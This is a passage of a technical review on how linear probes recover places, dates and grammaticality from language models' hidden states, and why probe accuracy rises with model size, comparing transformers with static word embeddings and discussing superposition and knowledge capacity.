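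XLM-R, a multilingual encoder built on the same design, did worse than its peers. It may look weak for its size partly because so many of its parameters are in its vocabulary. To cover a hundred languages, it uses about 250,000 tokens, roughly five times as many as RoBERTa, and the vectors for those tokens add a lot to its parameter count without making its layers wider or deeper.

### The same number of principal components

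Barenholtz reduced the hidden states of both transformers to 300 principal components, the length of the static embeddings in the same study, so the probes on both had the same number of weights. The table gives R² only for held-out items that the static embeddings covered, so the full-width scores are slightly higher than the 0.74 and 0.87 above.

| Model | Input to the probe | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
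|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | all 2,560 numbers | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 300 components | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Llama-2-7B | all 4,096 numbers | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Llama-2-7B | 300 components | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.76 |

The reduction lowers each model's score by 0.01 to 0.03. Llama's lead stays at 0.12 on latitude and 0.09 on longitude, and rises from 0.08 to 0.09 on year of death. So the difference in width explains essentially none of the gap between these two models. Overfitting can't explain it either, because with more than 25,000 training names, fitting 300 weights adds only about 1% to the variance that no linear probe could predict.

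These two models belong to different families, however, so the comparison doesn't isolate size. Gurnee and Tegmark ran the same kind of test on all three Llama-2 models, using probes with a hundred to a thousand times fewer weights than the full ones. They again published curves without a table, and they discuss the shape of the curves rather than the differences between sizes. As they added components, the rank correlation rose much faster than R². They conclude that the dozen or so strongest components already contain the layout of places and dates, and that the probe needs the rest to convert it into degrees or years. The first several components aren't enough because they mostly separate types of entity, such as cities from lakes.

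In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) varied model size within one family but gave the probe the same number of components each time. They used three versions of Qwen, with 1.5B, 7B and 14B parameters, that DeepSeek had trained to reason step by step. The prompt shows a small tree of numbered nodes and asks for the shortest path between two of them. Because the numbering is random in each puzzle, the model has to get the tree's structure from the text, much as it does with the contents of boxes. Dawes and colleagues took the hidden states at the nodes in the model's answer and reduced them to 10 components. They then trained a probe to map those 10 numbers into a space where the distance between two nodes matches the number of steps between them in the tree.

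The probe's error still fell as the models grew. Each probe had the same 10 inputs, so the number of the probe's weights can't be the cause. But the larger models also solved more of the puzzles, and the probe was more accurate on puzzles the model had solved. The lower error could therefore come from a larger share of solved puzzles, even if the larger models don't encode each puzzle more clearly.

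A fixed number of components can still discard more from one model than from another. Dawes and colleagues found that the probe on their 14B model improved substantially between 10 and 50 components, so the first 10 had missed much of the structure. Barenholtz measured how well a probe orders places within a country by subtracting each country's average from both the predictions and the true values and correlating what remained. For latitude, the reduction to 300 components lowered this correlation from 0.35 to 0.29 in Llama-2-7B, the model with more local detail, but only from 0.20 to 0.18 in Pythia-2.8B.

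Wider states also keep some advantage after the components are reduced. In the earlier example, where every entry equals latitude plus independent noise, the first principal component is the average of all the entries. A probe on that component has a single weight at any width but still scores higher on the wider state. Matching the components therefore shows that extra probe weights matter little, but it can't rule out a benefit from averaging over more entries.

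### Probes limited to a few neurons

In an older study, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues restricted the probe much more severely. They probed individual neurons, the units inside each layer that compute what the layer adds to the hidden state, in seven Pythia models from 70M to 6.9B parameters. They started with 256 neurons, then repeatedly dropped those with the smallest weights and retrained the probe until one was left. They tested for more than 100 yes-or-no features, including a person's occupation, the programming language of a file and the part of speech of a word.

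The number of neurons a probe needed depended on both the feature and the size of the model. Probes for facts about people and for programming languages needed fewer neurons in larger models. Size made hardly any difference for parts of speech and for compound words such as "social security". Some of the simplest features, such as capitalisation, seemed to need fewer neurons in the smallest models.

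Limiting the probe to a few neurons fixes its number of weights, but a larger model still has more neurons to choose from. The 70M model has about 12,000 and the 6.9B model about 524,000, so the larger model's best single neuron might score higher simply because the search covered more candidates. However, the search for part-of-speech neurons had the same larger pool, and scores there improved little. Unless those scores were already near their maximum, the larger pool can't fully explain the improvement on facts.

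The method may understate what larger models encode. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in computer code and shouting online. A probe that reads one neuron would detect words in capitals less accurately in the larger model, even though that model makes finer distinctions. Larger models also seem to depend less on any one neuron. Switching off a neuron that responds to French raised the prediction loss on French text by 8% in the 70M model and by 0.2% in the 6.9B model.

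The study's findings don't apply directly to coordinates, because every feature it tested was binary. Gurnee and colleagues weren't confident that the findings would hold for continuous quantities like latitude.

### Grammar improves with size too

In that study, size helped with facts about people but not with parts of speech. A much broader test of grammar contradicts one possible reading of this result, that larger models mainly improve in their knowledge of the world. In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) probed 25 models, from Pythia-14M to Qwen3-14B, for whether a sentence is grammatical.

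They used an especially simple probe. Let μ₁ be the average hidden state of the grammatical training sentences and μ₀ the average for the ungrammatical ones. The probe is the difference between the two:

θ = μ₁ − μ₀

The probe subtracts the overall average from a new sentence's hidden state to get x, then classifies the sentence as grammatical if θᵀx is greater than zero. Its weights aren't optimized, so it has much less opportunity to fit coincidences than ridge regression does.

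Li and Kim built the probe from 1,600 sentences at a time, taken from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook. They tested it on 67 datasets from a different source, each covering one kind of error, such as "These dogs likes to jump". They counted the probe as successful on a dataset if it beat probes with shuffled labels by a statistically significant margin of at least five percentage points. It succeeded on 9 of the 67 datasets (13.4%) in Pythia-14M, 63 (94.0%) in Qwen3-14B, and at least 27 in every other model. Parameter count predicted the success rate better than any other factor they considered. In a follow-up experiment, it accounted for 59% of the variation between models when the probe used the last token of the sentence.

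So the rise in probe accuracy with model size isn't specific to places, dates or other properties of the world. It also appears for some properties of language, but not all. Parts of speech may have shown no rise because even a 70M model handles them well, while a small model has more room to improve at judging a whole sentence.

Width may still contribute, since Pythia-14M has 128 numbers in its hidden state and Qwen3-14B has 5,120. As a control, Li and Kim also probed the token just before the error, where the grammatical and ungrammatical versions are still equally acceptable. The probes found no signal there in any of the 25 models, so a wide hidden state doesn't make probes succeed when there is no signal. It could still make a faint signal easier to detect.

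Li and Kim also compared how often the probe scored the grammatical sentence in a pair higher with how often the model itself gave that sentence a higher probability. In small models the probe did worse than the probabilities, by up to 13.4 percentage points. In larger models the gap shrank and then reversed, with the probe ahead by up to 6.9 points. Small models therefore distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones better than the probe's accuracy suggests. Some of the rise in probe accuracy must come from larger models encoding the distinction more cleanly along one direction in the last layer, rather than from their being better at grammar.

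### More parameters at the same width and depth

A mixture-of-experts model, unlike an ordinary transformer, can gain many parameters without becoming wider or deeper. Each of its layers contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. OLMoE-1B-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, has about 7B parameters and uses about 1B of them for each token. It has the same width (2,048) and number of layers (16) as Pythia-1B.

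OLMoE has nearly seven times as many parameters as Pythia-1B but did no better on the binding task. Probe accuracy was 0.235 for OLMoE and 0.300 for Pythia-1B, and the models' own accuracy was 0.229 and 0.226. Of these comparisons, this one comes closest to changing size alone, and it suggests that extra parameters don't by themselves improve binding. The extra experts might still help with places and dates, since a model can store more facts in them even if each token uses only a few experts. A coordinate probe on the same two models would test this.

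For places, the number of probe weights explains very little of the rise in probe accuracy with model size in ordinary transformers. Reducing Pythia-2.8B to 300 components lowered R² by at most 0.02, while R² rose by 0.41 from Pythia-14M to Pythia-2.8B. Reducing all the Pythia models to 128 components, the full width of the smallest, would give a more exact figure. The rise of 0.03 from Llama-2-7B to Llama-2-70B is harder to judge because it is so small. But removing more than nine tenths of the 7B model's dimensions lowered its R² by only 0.01 to 0.02, so doubling the dimensions probably adds less than that.

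The Pythia models were also trained on nearly the same text, so differences in training data can't explain much of the rise in probe accuracy within that family. The remaining possible explanations are the number of parameters, the depth, how the model itself uses a wider hidden state, and settings such as the learning rate. Separating their effects would require models trained on identical text with the same parameter count, some wide and shallow and others narrow and deep.

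## What the larger models' extra accuracy consists of

A probe's R² on coordinates can rise because the probe places Lille north of Marseille more reliably, or because it places fewer French towns in Canada. Only the first improvement requires anything like a map of France. Barenholtz compared Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B with static embeddings, which ignore context, to find out which kind of improvement better models provide.

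Static embeddings also did well in an older comparison. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, trained probes on the names of 3,527 cities and compared each linear probe's average error with that of a probe trained on shuffled coordinates. The error was 50% lower for Word2Vec, a set of static vectors, 36% lower for GPT-2, 45% lower for the smaller version of BERT and 56% lower for the larger one. The average errors were between 2,500 and 5,000 km, accurate enough to identify a city's continent but not much more.

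### The same names as static vectors

The first version of Barenholtz's paper, from March 2026, used only 100 cities and 194 historical figures. Probes on GloVe, another set of static vectors, reached an R² of 0.71 for latitude and 0.78 for longitude. These scores aren't directly comparable with Llama-2-70B's 0.91, which came from a far larger list. A later revision used Gurnee and Tegmark's own places and historical figures, with the same train/test split. Probes on GloVe then reached only 0.47 and 0.53 on coordinates, and 0.50 on year of death.

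GloVe learns its vectors from how often words appear near each other in Wikipedia and news text. For a name of several words, Barenholtz averaged the words' vectors. This method can't distinguish Georgia the country from Georgia the American state, so the revision also uses Wikipedia2Vec, which learns vectors for the subjects of Wikipedia articles as well as for words, and therefore has a separate vector for each Georgia.

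The table covers the 5,984 places and 4,707 people in the test set that have such an entity vector. Where a cell has two numbers, they are for latitude and longitude. The within-country and within-century correlations measure only the ordering inside each group.

| Input to the probe | Places: R² | Places: within-country correlation | Places: median error | Year of death: R² | Year of death: within-century correlation | Year of death: median error |
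|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, word average | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 0.04 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, word average | 0.61 / 0.66 | 0.13 / 0.09 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 0.07 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 0.14 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 0.10 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km | 0.82 | 0.12 | 84 years |

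Entity vectors match Pythia-2.8B on places and beat it on year of death. Compared with Llama-2-7B, they are statistically indistinguishable on year of death, and their R² is 0.11 lower on places. So once someone has identified which entity a name refers to, fixed word associations can reproduce most of the transformers' R².

Pythia and the entity vectors have nearly the same R² on places, but Pythia's median error is half as large. Since R² depends on squared errors, Pythia must place many names fairly close to their true positions and a minority very far away, while the entity vectors are moderately wrong about most of them. Ambiguous names are a likely source of Pythia's worst errors, because Pythia has to determine from the name alone which Georgia is meant, while the entity vectors don't have this ambiguity.

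Barenholtz also looked for words whose GloVe vectors are more similar to the names of places further east, west, north or south. Names of eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and names of western places are closer to American universities such as Purdue. Names of southern places are closer to words such as "Mozambican" and "dengue". A probe can combine many such associations into a rough position, even though none of these words specifies a coordinate. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive mathematically when this should work.

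Averaged word vectors are a fairly easy baseline to beat, though. Garg's spelling baseline for world places, 0.61, is higher than the GloVe and Word2Vec scores on the same dataset.

### An R² of 0.96 from the country alone

To see how much of the R² could come from sorting places by country, Barenholtz used an oracle, a hypothetical predictor with access to the right label. For each test place, it predicts the average position of the training places in the same country. Its R² is close to the share of the variance that lies between countries:

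R² ≈ 1 − (variance within countries) / (total variance)

The oracle scores 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, well above Llama-2-7B, although it puts Lille and Marseille at the same point.

A small example shows how little the arrangement inside a country matters to R². Take three countries with three towns each. The towns' latitudes are 8, 10 and 12 in the first country, 28, 30 and 32 in the second, and 48, 50 and 52 in the third. The average is 30, and the squared distances from it add up to 2,424. The squared distances from each country's own average add up to only 24. Now compare three probes:

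| Predictions | Sum of squared errors | R² | Within-country correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every town at its country's average | 24 | 0.99 | undefined, since nothing varies |
| North and south swapped inside every country | 96 | 0.96 | −1 |
| Eight towns exactly right, the town at 10 predicted at 50 | 1,600 | 0.34 | 0.15 |

The second probe reverses the order of towns within every country and still has an R² of 0.96. The third probe places every town perfectly except one, which it puts in the wrong country, and its R² falls sharply. A model can therefore raise R² a lot by avoiding mistakes about countries, but hardly at all by improving the layout within them.

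The last row also shows how sensitive the within-country correlation is to a single misplaced town, which lowers it to 0.15 even though the probe gets the other eight exactly right. On the slightly larger set of 6,690 test places that GloVe covers, the correlation for latitude is 0.06 for GloVe, 0.20 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.35 for Llama-2-7B. Some of that increase could come from fewer misplaced towns rather than better ordering.

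Within continents, the transformers' advantage is much larger. The correlation for latitude is 0.33 for GloVe, 0.64 for Pythia and 0.80 for Llama. But the oracle reaches 0.92, so sorting places by country could account for the whole advantage.

Barenholtz then replaced each of the probe's predictions with the average prediction for the place's true country. This discards any ordering within countries, yet the R² of Llama-2-7B rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and to 0.94 for longitude. Averaging by the true country also moves misplaced towns most of the way back, so R² can rise even when the discarded ordering was accurate. In the last row of the example, it raises R² from 0.34 to 0.77 while discarding a nearly perfect map. The rise on Llama does show that its probe still makes mistakes about countries that noticeably lower its R². Its median error of 758 km is further evidence of this,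 since a probe that put every town in mainland France at the country's centre would never be off by that much.

The same argument is weaker for dates. An oracle given the century of each person's death has an R² of 1.00, but sorting people into the right centuries, in the right order, already dates them to within a few decades, whereas a country label contains no coordinates until the probe supplies them. R² is still a lenient score for dates, because an oracle given only the era (before 500, 500 to 1400, or later) reaches 0.80, slightly more than the 0.78 of Llama-2-7B on the larger test set.

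### Removing country information from the hidden states

The oracle shows what sorting by country could achieve. To find out what the hidden states contain, Barenholtz removed information from them and trained new probes on what was left.

In the first test, Barenholtz fitted a linear map from the names' static vectors to their hidden states and subtracted the map's predictions. This removed at most a third of the variance in the hidden states but most of the probe's accuracy. On coordinates, R² fell from 0.88 to 0.27–0.39 for Llama-2-7B, and from 0.76 and 0.79 to 0.20–0.29 for Pythia-2.8B. Removing an equal share of variance along random directions, or using the static vectors of the wrong names, made almost no difference to accuracy.

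So the probe relies mostly on information that static vectors also contain. But both kinds of vector reflect which country a place is in, and that alone could explain the result. Barenholtz therefore ran a second test that removed everything a linear map could predict from the country label, and R² fell to 0.01 or less in both models.

Even a model with a perfect map would fail in the same way, so this result is not decisive. Suppose the hidden state in the three-country example contained each town's exact latitude. Subtracting the part that the country label predicts leaves −2, 0 and 2 in every country. The best possible probe could then explain only 24 of the 2,424 in total squared variation, an R² of 0.01. The new probe's within-country correlation is more informative. It would be about zero if the hidden states held only country membership, and 1 if they held exact positions.

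| | Pythia-2.8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Full hidden state | 0.20 / 0.12 | 0.35 / 0.23 |
| Country removed | 0.47 / 0.49 | 0.55 / 0.53 |
| Country and random directions removed | 0.46 / 0.49 | 0.54 / 0.52 |
| Country and static vectors removed | 0.37 / 0.34 | 0.46 / 0.39 |

Both models encode the order of places within countries far better than their original probes showed. Those probes had to separate countries first, because nearly all the squared error comes from differences between countries, and their mistakes about countries hid the order of places within each one. Once the country information is removed, a probe can use its weights for the remaining differences.

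The gap between the models also shrinks after the removal. On the full hidden states, Llama's correlation is higher than Pythia's by 0.15 for latitude and 0.11 for longitude, but after the removal these leads fall to 0.08 and 0.04. Much of Llama's apparent advantage in local detail therefore seems to come from putting fewer places in the wrong country. Barenholtz gives no interval for the difference between the two models, so even the remaining lead is uncertain.

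The last row is the best evidence that transformers contain something static vectors lack. Removing the static information beyond country membership lowered the correlations by 0.07 to 0.15 more than removing random directions did, so transformers and static vectors share some of the finer ordering. But most of the ordering survived. This test must have used averaged word vectors, because the test set includes places without an entity vector. Entity vectors order places within countries better, so using them might have removed more of the ordering.

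For historical figures, by contrast, neither model had much order within centuries even before static information was removed. Removing century information left a correlation of only 0.13 for Llama and 0.09 for Pythia, and removing static information as well lowered it to 0.03 and zero.

### Leaving out continents and periods

When Gurnee and Tegmark held out one country at a time, the probe's training data usually still included that country's neighbours. Barenholtz held out whole continents, which left no nearby examples in the training data. Probes on every representation then did worse than always guessing the average position.

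| | R² with random test items | R² with continents held out | R² for year of death with periods held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.48 / 0.55 | −0.52 / −0.89 | −0.11 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity | 0.79 / 0.79 | −0.03 / −0.68 | −0.27 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.75 / 0.79 | −0.31 / −0.74 | 0.11 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.89 | −0.22 / −0.64 | 0.19 |

For places in the Americas, the median error in longitude on Llama-2-7B was about 152 degrees, which would put a town at 90° west near Iran. The probe seems to learn each region's location from the labels. If the model encoded latitude and longitude along the same two directions worldwide, the probe could have learned those directions from the other continents and applied them to the Americas.

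A model could fail this test and still have a usable map. If it encoded places as points on a globe, no single direction in the hidden state would correspond to longitude, because longitude runs in a circle. A linear probe could approximate longitude on the continents it was trained on but be very inaccurate elsewhere, which would help explain why probes recover longitude less accurately than latitude. But a globe's north-south axis is straight, so the poor latitude scores are hard to reconcile with a clean global map.

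Holding out periods gave a more favourable result for the transformers. Barenholtz cut the years of death into five blocks with equal numbers of people and held out each in turn. The transformers' R² stayed above zero, while that of every static representation fell below it. The entity vectors (which cover fewer of the people) had tied with Llama-2-7B on random test items but did worst here. Representations that score equally on familiar periods can evidently differ in how well they generalise to a missing one. Even so, an R² of 0.19 on held-out periods is far below the 0.78 that Llama reached on random test items.

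### Word associations or a map

These results may mean that language models encode the same kind of word associations as static vectors, only more fully. Places in one country share a language, a currency, institutions and neighbouring towns, and people from one century share events and vocabulary. A model with more capacity or more training text could learn these associations for more obscure names, and so place more of them in the right country or century. This interpretation fits both the success of the entity vectors and the failure on held-out continents.

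Some of the models' answers also seem to come from sorting by region. Fulman, Memduhoğlu and Zipf (2024), in *Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B for the direction between well-known cities. Toronto, for example, lies south of Portland, Oregon, although Canada lies mostly north of the United States. On seven pairs like this, where the larger regions suggest the wrong answer, GPT-4 was right 33% of the time and Llama-2-70B 7%. On seven other pairs, every model scored above 85%. GPT-4 printed the correct coordinates of Portland and Toronto but still got the direction wrong.

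But people make the same mistake. Reno is northwest of San Diego, but in a 1978 experiment by Stevens and Coupe, most subjects thought it was northeast, because Nevada is mostly east of California. So such errors don't show that a model or a person has no map at all.

The other reading is that the transformers have finer structure that static vectors lack. The main evidence is that the ordering within countries remained after both removals and that the median errors were much smaller. Answers from newer models also suggest that the improvement goes beyond countries. When Truong and colleagues asked for the city at given coordinates, Qwen3-8B named the right country 59.4% of the time and the right city 1.0% of the time, compared with 96.8% and 23.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Among answers with the right country, the share with the right city was therefore about 2% for Qwen3-8B and 24% for Gemini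 2.5 Pro.

A model that encoded only the nested regions each town belongs to, such as its province and country, would also order towns quite well, so finer structure isn't necessarily a map. The two explanations predict clearly different scores only when a place's position conflicts with what its name and neighbours suggest, or when the probe was trained on no nearby places. Barenholtz recommends such tests and doesn't claim that language models lack internal models of the world.

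Comparisons with static vectors also can't show what a model does with the information. In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) altered the spatial representations in two transformers, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo, and found that this affected next-word prediction and performance on a task that depends on geography. This effect shows that the models use the information, although they could use word associations in the same way.

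The comparison between the entity vectors and the transformers is not quite fair. Wikipedia2Vec learns from Wikipedia, which is also the source of most of the names, and Wikipedia articles tend to mention where a place is or when a person lived. Entity vectors exist for only 89% of the places and 63% of the figures, and those items are easier for every method. For places without an entity vector, the R² of Llama-2-7B is about 0.70 instead of 0.90. The drop is similar for the word vectors and Pythia, so the ranking should be the same on the full dataset, but the scores would be lower than those in the first table.

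### What is known within one model family

Barenholtz tested one model from each family. Llama-2-7B is larger than Pythia-2.8B but was also trained on far more text, so the comparison shows what a more accurate model adds but doesn't isolate the effect of size.

Comparisons of models from the same model family give indirect evidence. Liétard and colleagues measured how much more similar two cities' vectors are when the cities are in the same country. This difference rose from 0.06 in the smaller version of BERT to 0.12 in the larger one, but fell from 0.03 to 0.01 in RoBERTa, so larger models didn't consistently group cities more strongly by country.

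In Llama-2, the proximity error on world places stayed flat as model size increased, which suggests that the 70B model makes fewer gross mistakes than the 7B model but is no better at local detail. R² also rose with size on the American places in Gurnee and Tegmark's data. Sorting by country can't explain that rise, because the places are all in one country. The rise suggests finer detail, but sorting by state could also explain it, especially as the error on held-out states barely changed.

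Barenholtz has published the code, so someone could repeat the removal test on every size of Pythia and Llama-2. As R² rises, the within-country correlation after removing the country information should stay about the same if larger models only sort places better, but should also rise if they encode finer geography too.

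## Why a larger model could encode the world more accurately

Repeating the removal test at every size could show that larger models encode finer geography, but it wouldn't explain why. A larger model might keep finer detail from the statistics of its training text, suffer less interference between the many things it represents, or have room for rarer facts. Some mathematics and some measurements support each explanation, and all three could be true. But most of the measurements don't involve coordinate probes, so applying them to maps and timelines requires a further inference.

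### Finer detail from word statistics

A text that mentions 1914 is more likely to mention 1915 than 1870. Karkada and colleagues turn this into an assumption about words that lie along a timeline or on a map: how often two of them appear near each other depends only on the distance between them. If P_i is the frequency of word i, and P_ij is the frequency with which i and j appear close together, then

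P_ij / (P_i P_j) = C(distance from i to j)

The ratio is 1 when two words appear together only as often as chance predicts.

Methods such as Word2Vec learn vectors whose dot products approximate a table of these ratios, on a roughly logarithmic scale. Vectors with d entries can't reproduce the whole table, so the method keeps the table's d leading eigenvectors, the patterns that account for most of it. These patterns determine the geometry of the embedding.

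The months are evenly spaced around the year, so each row of their table is the row above it shifted by one month. The eigenvectors of such a table are sine and cosine waves, because multiplying a wave by the table averages it with shifted copies of itself. This changes the wave's height but not its frequency. One pair of components rises and falls once a year, the next pair twice, and so on. In Wikipedia, the association between months or years falls off roughly exponentially with distance. A wave of frequency k then has height

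a = √(2σ / (1 + σ²k²))

where σ is the distance over which the association fades. Faster waves have smaller heights, so the strongest components contain the slowest waves. The same order holds for historical years, which form a line with two ends instead of a loop.

A linear probe has to add these waves together to get the coordinate itself. If the coordinate x runs from −1 to 1, it can do this with a Fourier series:

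x = (2/π) × [sin(πx) − sin(2πx)/2 + sin(3πx)/3 − …]

The nth sine accounts for 6/(π²n²) of the variance in x, which is 61% for the first, 15% for the second and 7% for the third. After R sines, the unexplained share is at most 6/(π²R). A rough timeline therefore needs very few sines, but each further gain in precision needs many more.

Maps need more components than timelines, because waves can run across a map in any direction, and those that run diagonally help with neither latitude nor longitude. For a probe on the r strongest components and a target with D coordinates, Karkada and colleagues prove that some linear probe achieves

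1 − R² ≤ (6/π²) / ((r/V)^(1/D) − √D/2)

V is 2 for one coordinate and π for two. When r is large, the bound falls as r^(−1/D), so doubling the number of components halves the bound for dates but divides it by only √2 (about 1.4) for maps. The table shows the bound for several values of r.

| Components r | Bound on 1 − R², dates | Bound on 1 − R², maps |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.064 | 0.33 |
| 40 | 0.031 | 0.21 |
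| 100 | 0.012 | 0.12 |
| 200 | 0.006 | 0.08 |

The proof assumes evenly spaced points on a grid that wraps around at the edges, but neither history nor geography wraps around. It also covers only the error on the words used to fit the probe. Karkada and colleagues tested the prediction on the years 1900 to 2020, using embeddings they had trained on 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia. The error on the training years fell at about the predicted rate. The error on years left out of training peaked at 60 components, the same as the number of training years, as expected from overfitting.

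The assumption about distance is only approximately true. The two world wars put visible kinks in the waves because Wikipedia has so many articles about them. But the geometry is robust to missing data. When Karkada and colleagues erased the association between every pair of months from the table, embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still arranged the months in a circle, because seasonal words such as "ski" and "beach" supplied the missing information. Similarly, words such as "dengue" can help locate a town even if the text never mentions it alongside its neighbours.

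All of these proofs concern word embeddings. For large language models, Karkada and colleagues offer only a comparison, mainly with the hidden states of Google's Gemma 2 2B, where they found similar loops and waves for months, years and American states. Some of the structure in Gemma reflected how it splits text into tokens rather than time or place. Each digit is a separate token, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar hidden states, and the strongest component for the American states mostly marked which names had two tokens.

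Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extended the theory to other symmetries, including those of a sphere. They reanalysed hidden states for stars and other celestial objects, and in five of seven language models the components followed the predicted order of waves on a sphere. The three slowest-varying waves on a sphere are the three spatial coordinates of a point on it. If models represent the Earth this way too, they have the globe-like encoding that would make longitude hard for a linear probe to recover.

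Storan and colleagues note that an embedding with too few dimensions loses its weakest components. A wider model could therefore keep faster waves and encode finer detail, which would extend the theory to explain the effect of model size. However, Karkada and colleagues found that low-dimensional word embeddings reflected the geography of the American states more accurately than high-dimensional ones, because the strongest components are less sensitive to noise.

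A shortage of dimensions is unlikely to explain much of the improvement from Llama-2-7B to Llama-2-70B. Barenholtz's probes lost very little accuracy with only 300 components, so the thousands of weaker components added little that a linear probe could use. A shortage might still limit Pythia-14M, whose hidden state has only 128 numbers.

### Less interference in a wider hidden state

A hidden state with 4,096 numbers can have at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another. A language model has to represent far more properties than that, such as whether a text is in French or whether it mentions a dog. Researchers call these properties features, and they use the term superposition for a network representing more features than it has dimensions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that some of the directions must then overlap. Reading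 off one feature also picks up part of any overlapping feature that is active at the same time, which is called interference.

Interference is weaker in wider states because the average squared overlap between two random directions in d dimensions is 1/d. If u is a fixed direction and v is a random one, both of length 1, we can choose the axes so that u lies along the first. The overlap between u and v is then the first entry of v. The squares of v's d entries add up to 1, and v is equally likely to point in any direction, so each square averages 1/d.

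Suppose a hidden state of width d contains one feature of interest and 100 others, all with strength 1 and independent random directions. Projecting the hidden state onto the direction of the feature of interest gives the correct value plus noise with a variance of about 100/d. This variance is 0.78 at the width of Pythia-14M, 0.024 at that of Llama-2-7B and 0.012 at that of Llama-2-70B. A trained probe can reduce the noise by tilting away from the directions that interfere most, but it has fewer dimensions to work with in a narrow model.

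Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied how this affects a network's loss, the prediction error that training minimises. They trained a small network to compress up to 10,240 features into m numbers and then reconstruct them. By adjusting how strongly training shrank the weights, they could make the network give directions only to the features that appeared most often in the data, or to all the features, with overlapping directions.

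When the network left out the rare features, its loss came mostly from those omissions, so it depended on how common the omitted features were. When the network represented all the features, the loss came mostly from overlaps between them and fell as 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies. If the frequencies dropped off very steeply, the loss fell faster.

Liu and colleagues then turned to four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and measured the overlaps in the final matrix, which converts hidden states into token scores. The average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m. To the models' loss they fitted

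L = C / m^α + L₀

where L₀ is the part that doesn't depend on size. The fitted α was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted value of 1.

This agreement is suggestive but doesn't establish the cause. Shi and colleagues point out that the 1/m prediction depends on how feature frequencies are distributed and on the directions being spread fairly evenly. They also argue that measurements of the final matrix can't identify what reduces the loss in the rest of the network. Depth also increases with width in these families. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't model depth and that errors in the layers' processing must also contribute to the loss.

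If the interference explanation is right, a wider hidden state lets the model store values with less interference, which also helps its later layers. The extra width also gives a probe more weights to overfit with. Reducing every model's hidden state to the same small number of components removes those extra weights, but it might also remove some of the real improvement.

Interference also affects which decoder a researcher should use. Shi and colleagues describe two features that share a single dimension. A linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, while a decoder with a ReLU can recover both almost perfectly if each is rarely active. A linear probe might therefore underestimate what a narrow model represents. Gurnee and Tegmark's nonlinear probe did little better than a linear one on Llama-2, but they didn't report such a test for models as narrow as Pythia-14M.

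The unexplained variance for places falls more slowly than 1/d would imply. Pythia-2.8B is 20 times as wide as Pythia-14M, but the unexplained variance fell only from 0.66 to 0.25. Llama-2-70B is twice as wide as Llama-2-7B, but its unexplained variance on world places is 25% lower instead of 50%. Interference could still cause part of the error, and the rest could come from places that the model knows little about.

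### Room for rare facts

A rough calculation suggests that small models don't run out of space, at least for this dataset, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation. The Earth's land area is about 149 million square kilometres, or 14,900 squares of 100 km by 100 km. Identifying one square takes log₂ 14,900, or about 14 bits, so the locations of the 39,585 places in Gurnee and Tegmark's list would need about 550,000 bits. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, cites estimates that language models can store between 2 and 3.6 bits of knowledge per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, these locations would fit into about 275,000 parameters, less than a quarter of Pythia-14M's non-embedding parameters.

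But Pythia-14M also has to learn spelling, grammar and everything else that helps it predict text. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, tested how this competition affects the learning of facts. They wrote short biographies of 320,000 invented people, giving each person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. They mixed these biographies into ordinary web text and trained Pythia-style models, from 14M to 410M parameters, on 32 billion tokens.

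Models below a certain size learned almost none of the facts in the biographies, while those just above it recalled more than 60%. This critical size was smaller when biographies made up more of the training text. For a fixed model size, there was a similar threshold in the share of biographies, and longer training hardly helped below it. With a 20% share, a 70M-parameter model still had an accuracy near zero after it was trained on each biography about 3,000 times.

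Gu and colleagues compare the model to someone packing a knapsack, who has limited space and takes the items worth most per unit of space. In simplified form, suppose a model of capacity M has a loss of A × M^(−a) on web text. One more unit of capacity lowers that loss by aA × M^(−a−1), which shrinks as the model grows. Spending the unit on a fact that appears with frequency f lowers the total loss by f × g, where g is the benefit each time the fact comes up. The fact is worth storing when

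f × g > aA × M^(−a−1)

The lowest frequency worth storing is then proportional to M^(−(a+1)). Liu and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.35 for a, from DeepMind's Chinchilla models. At that value, a model with ten times the capacity should store facts about 22 times rarer. Gu and colleagues found a power law of this kind for their invented biographies and for real facts from Wikipedia.

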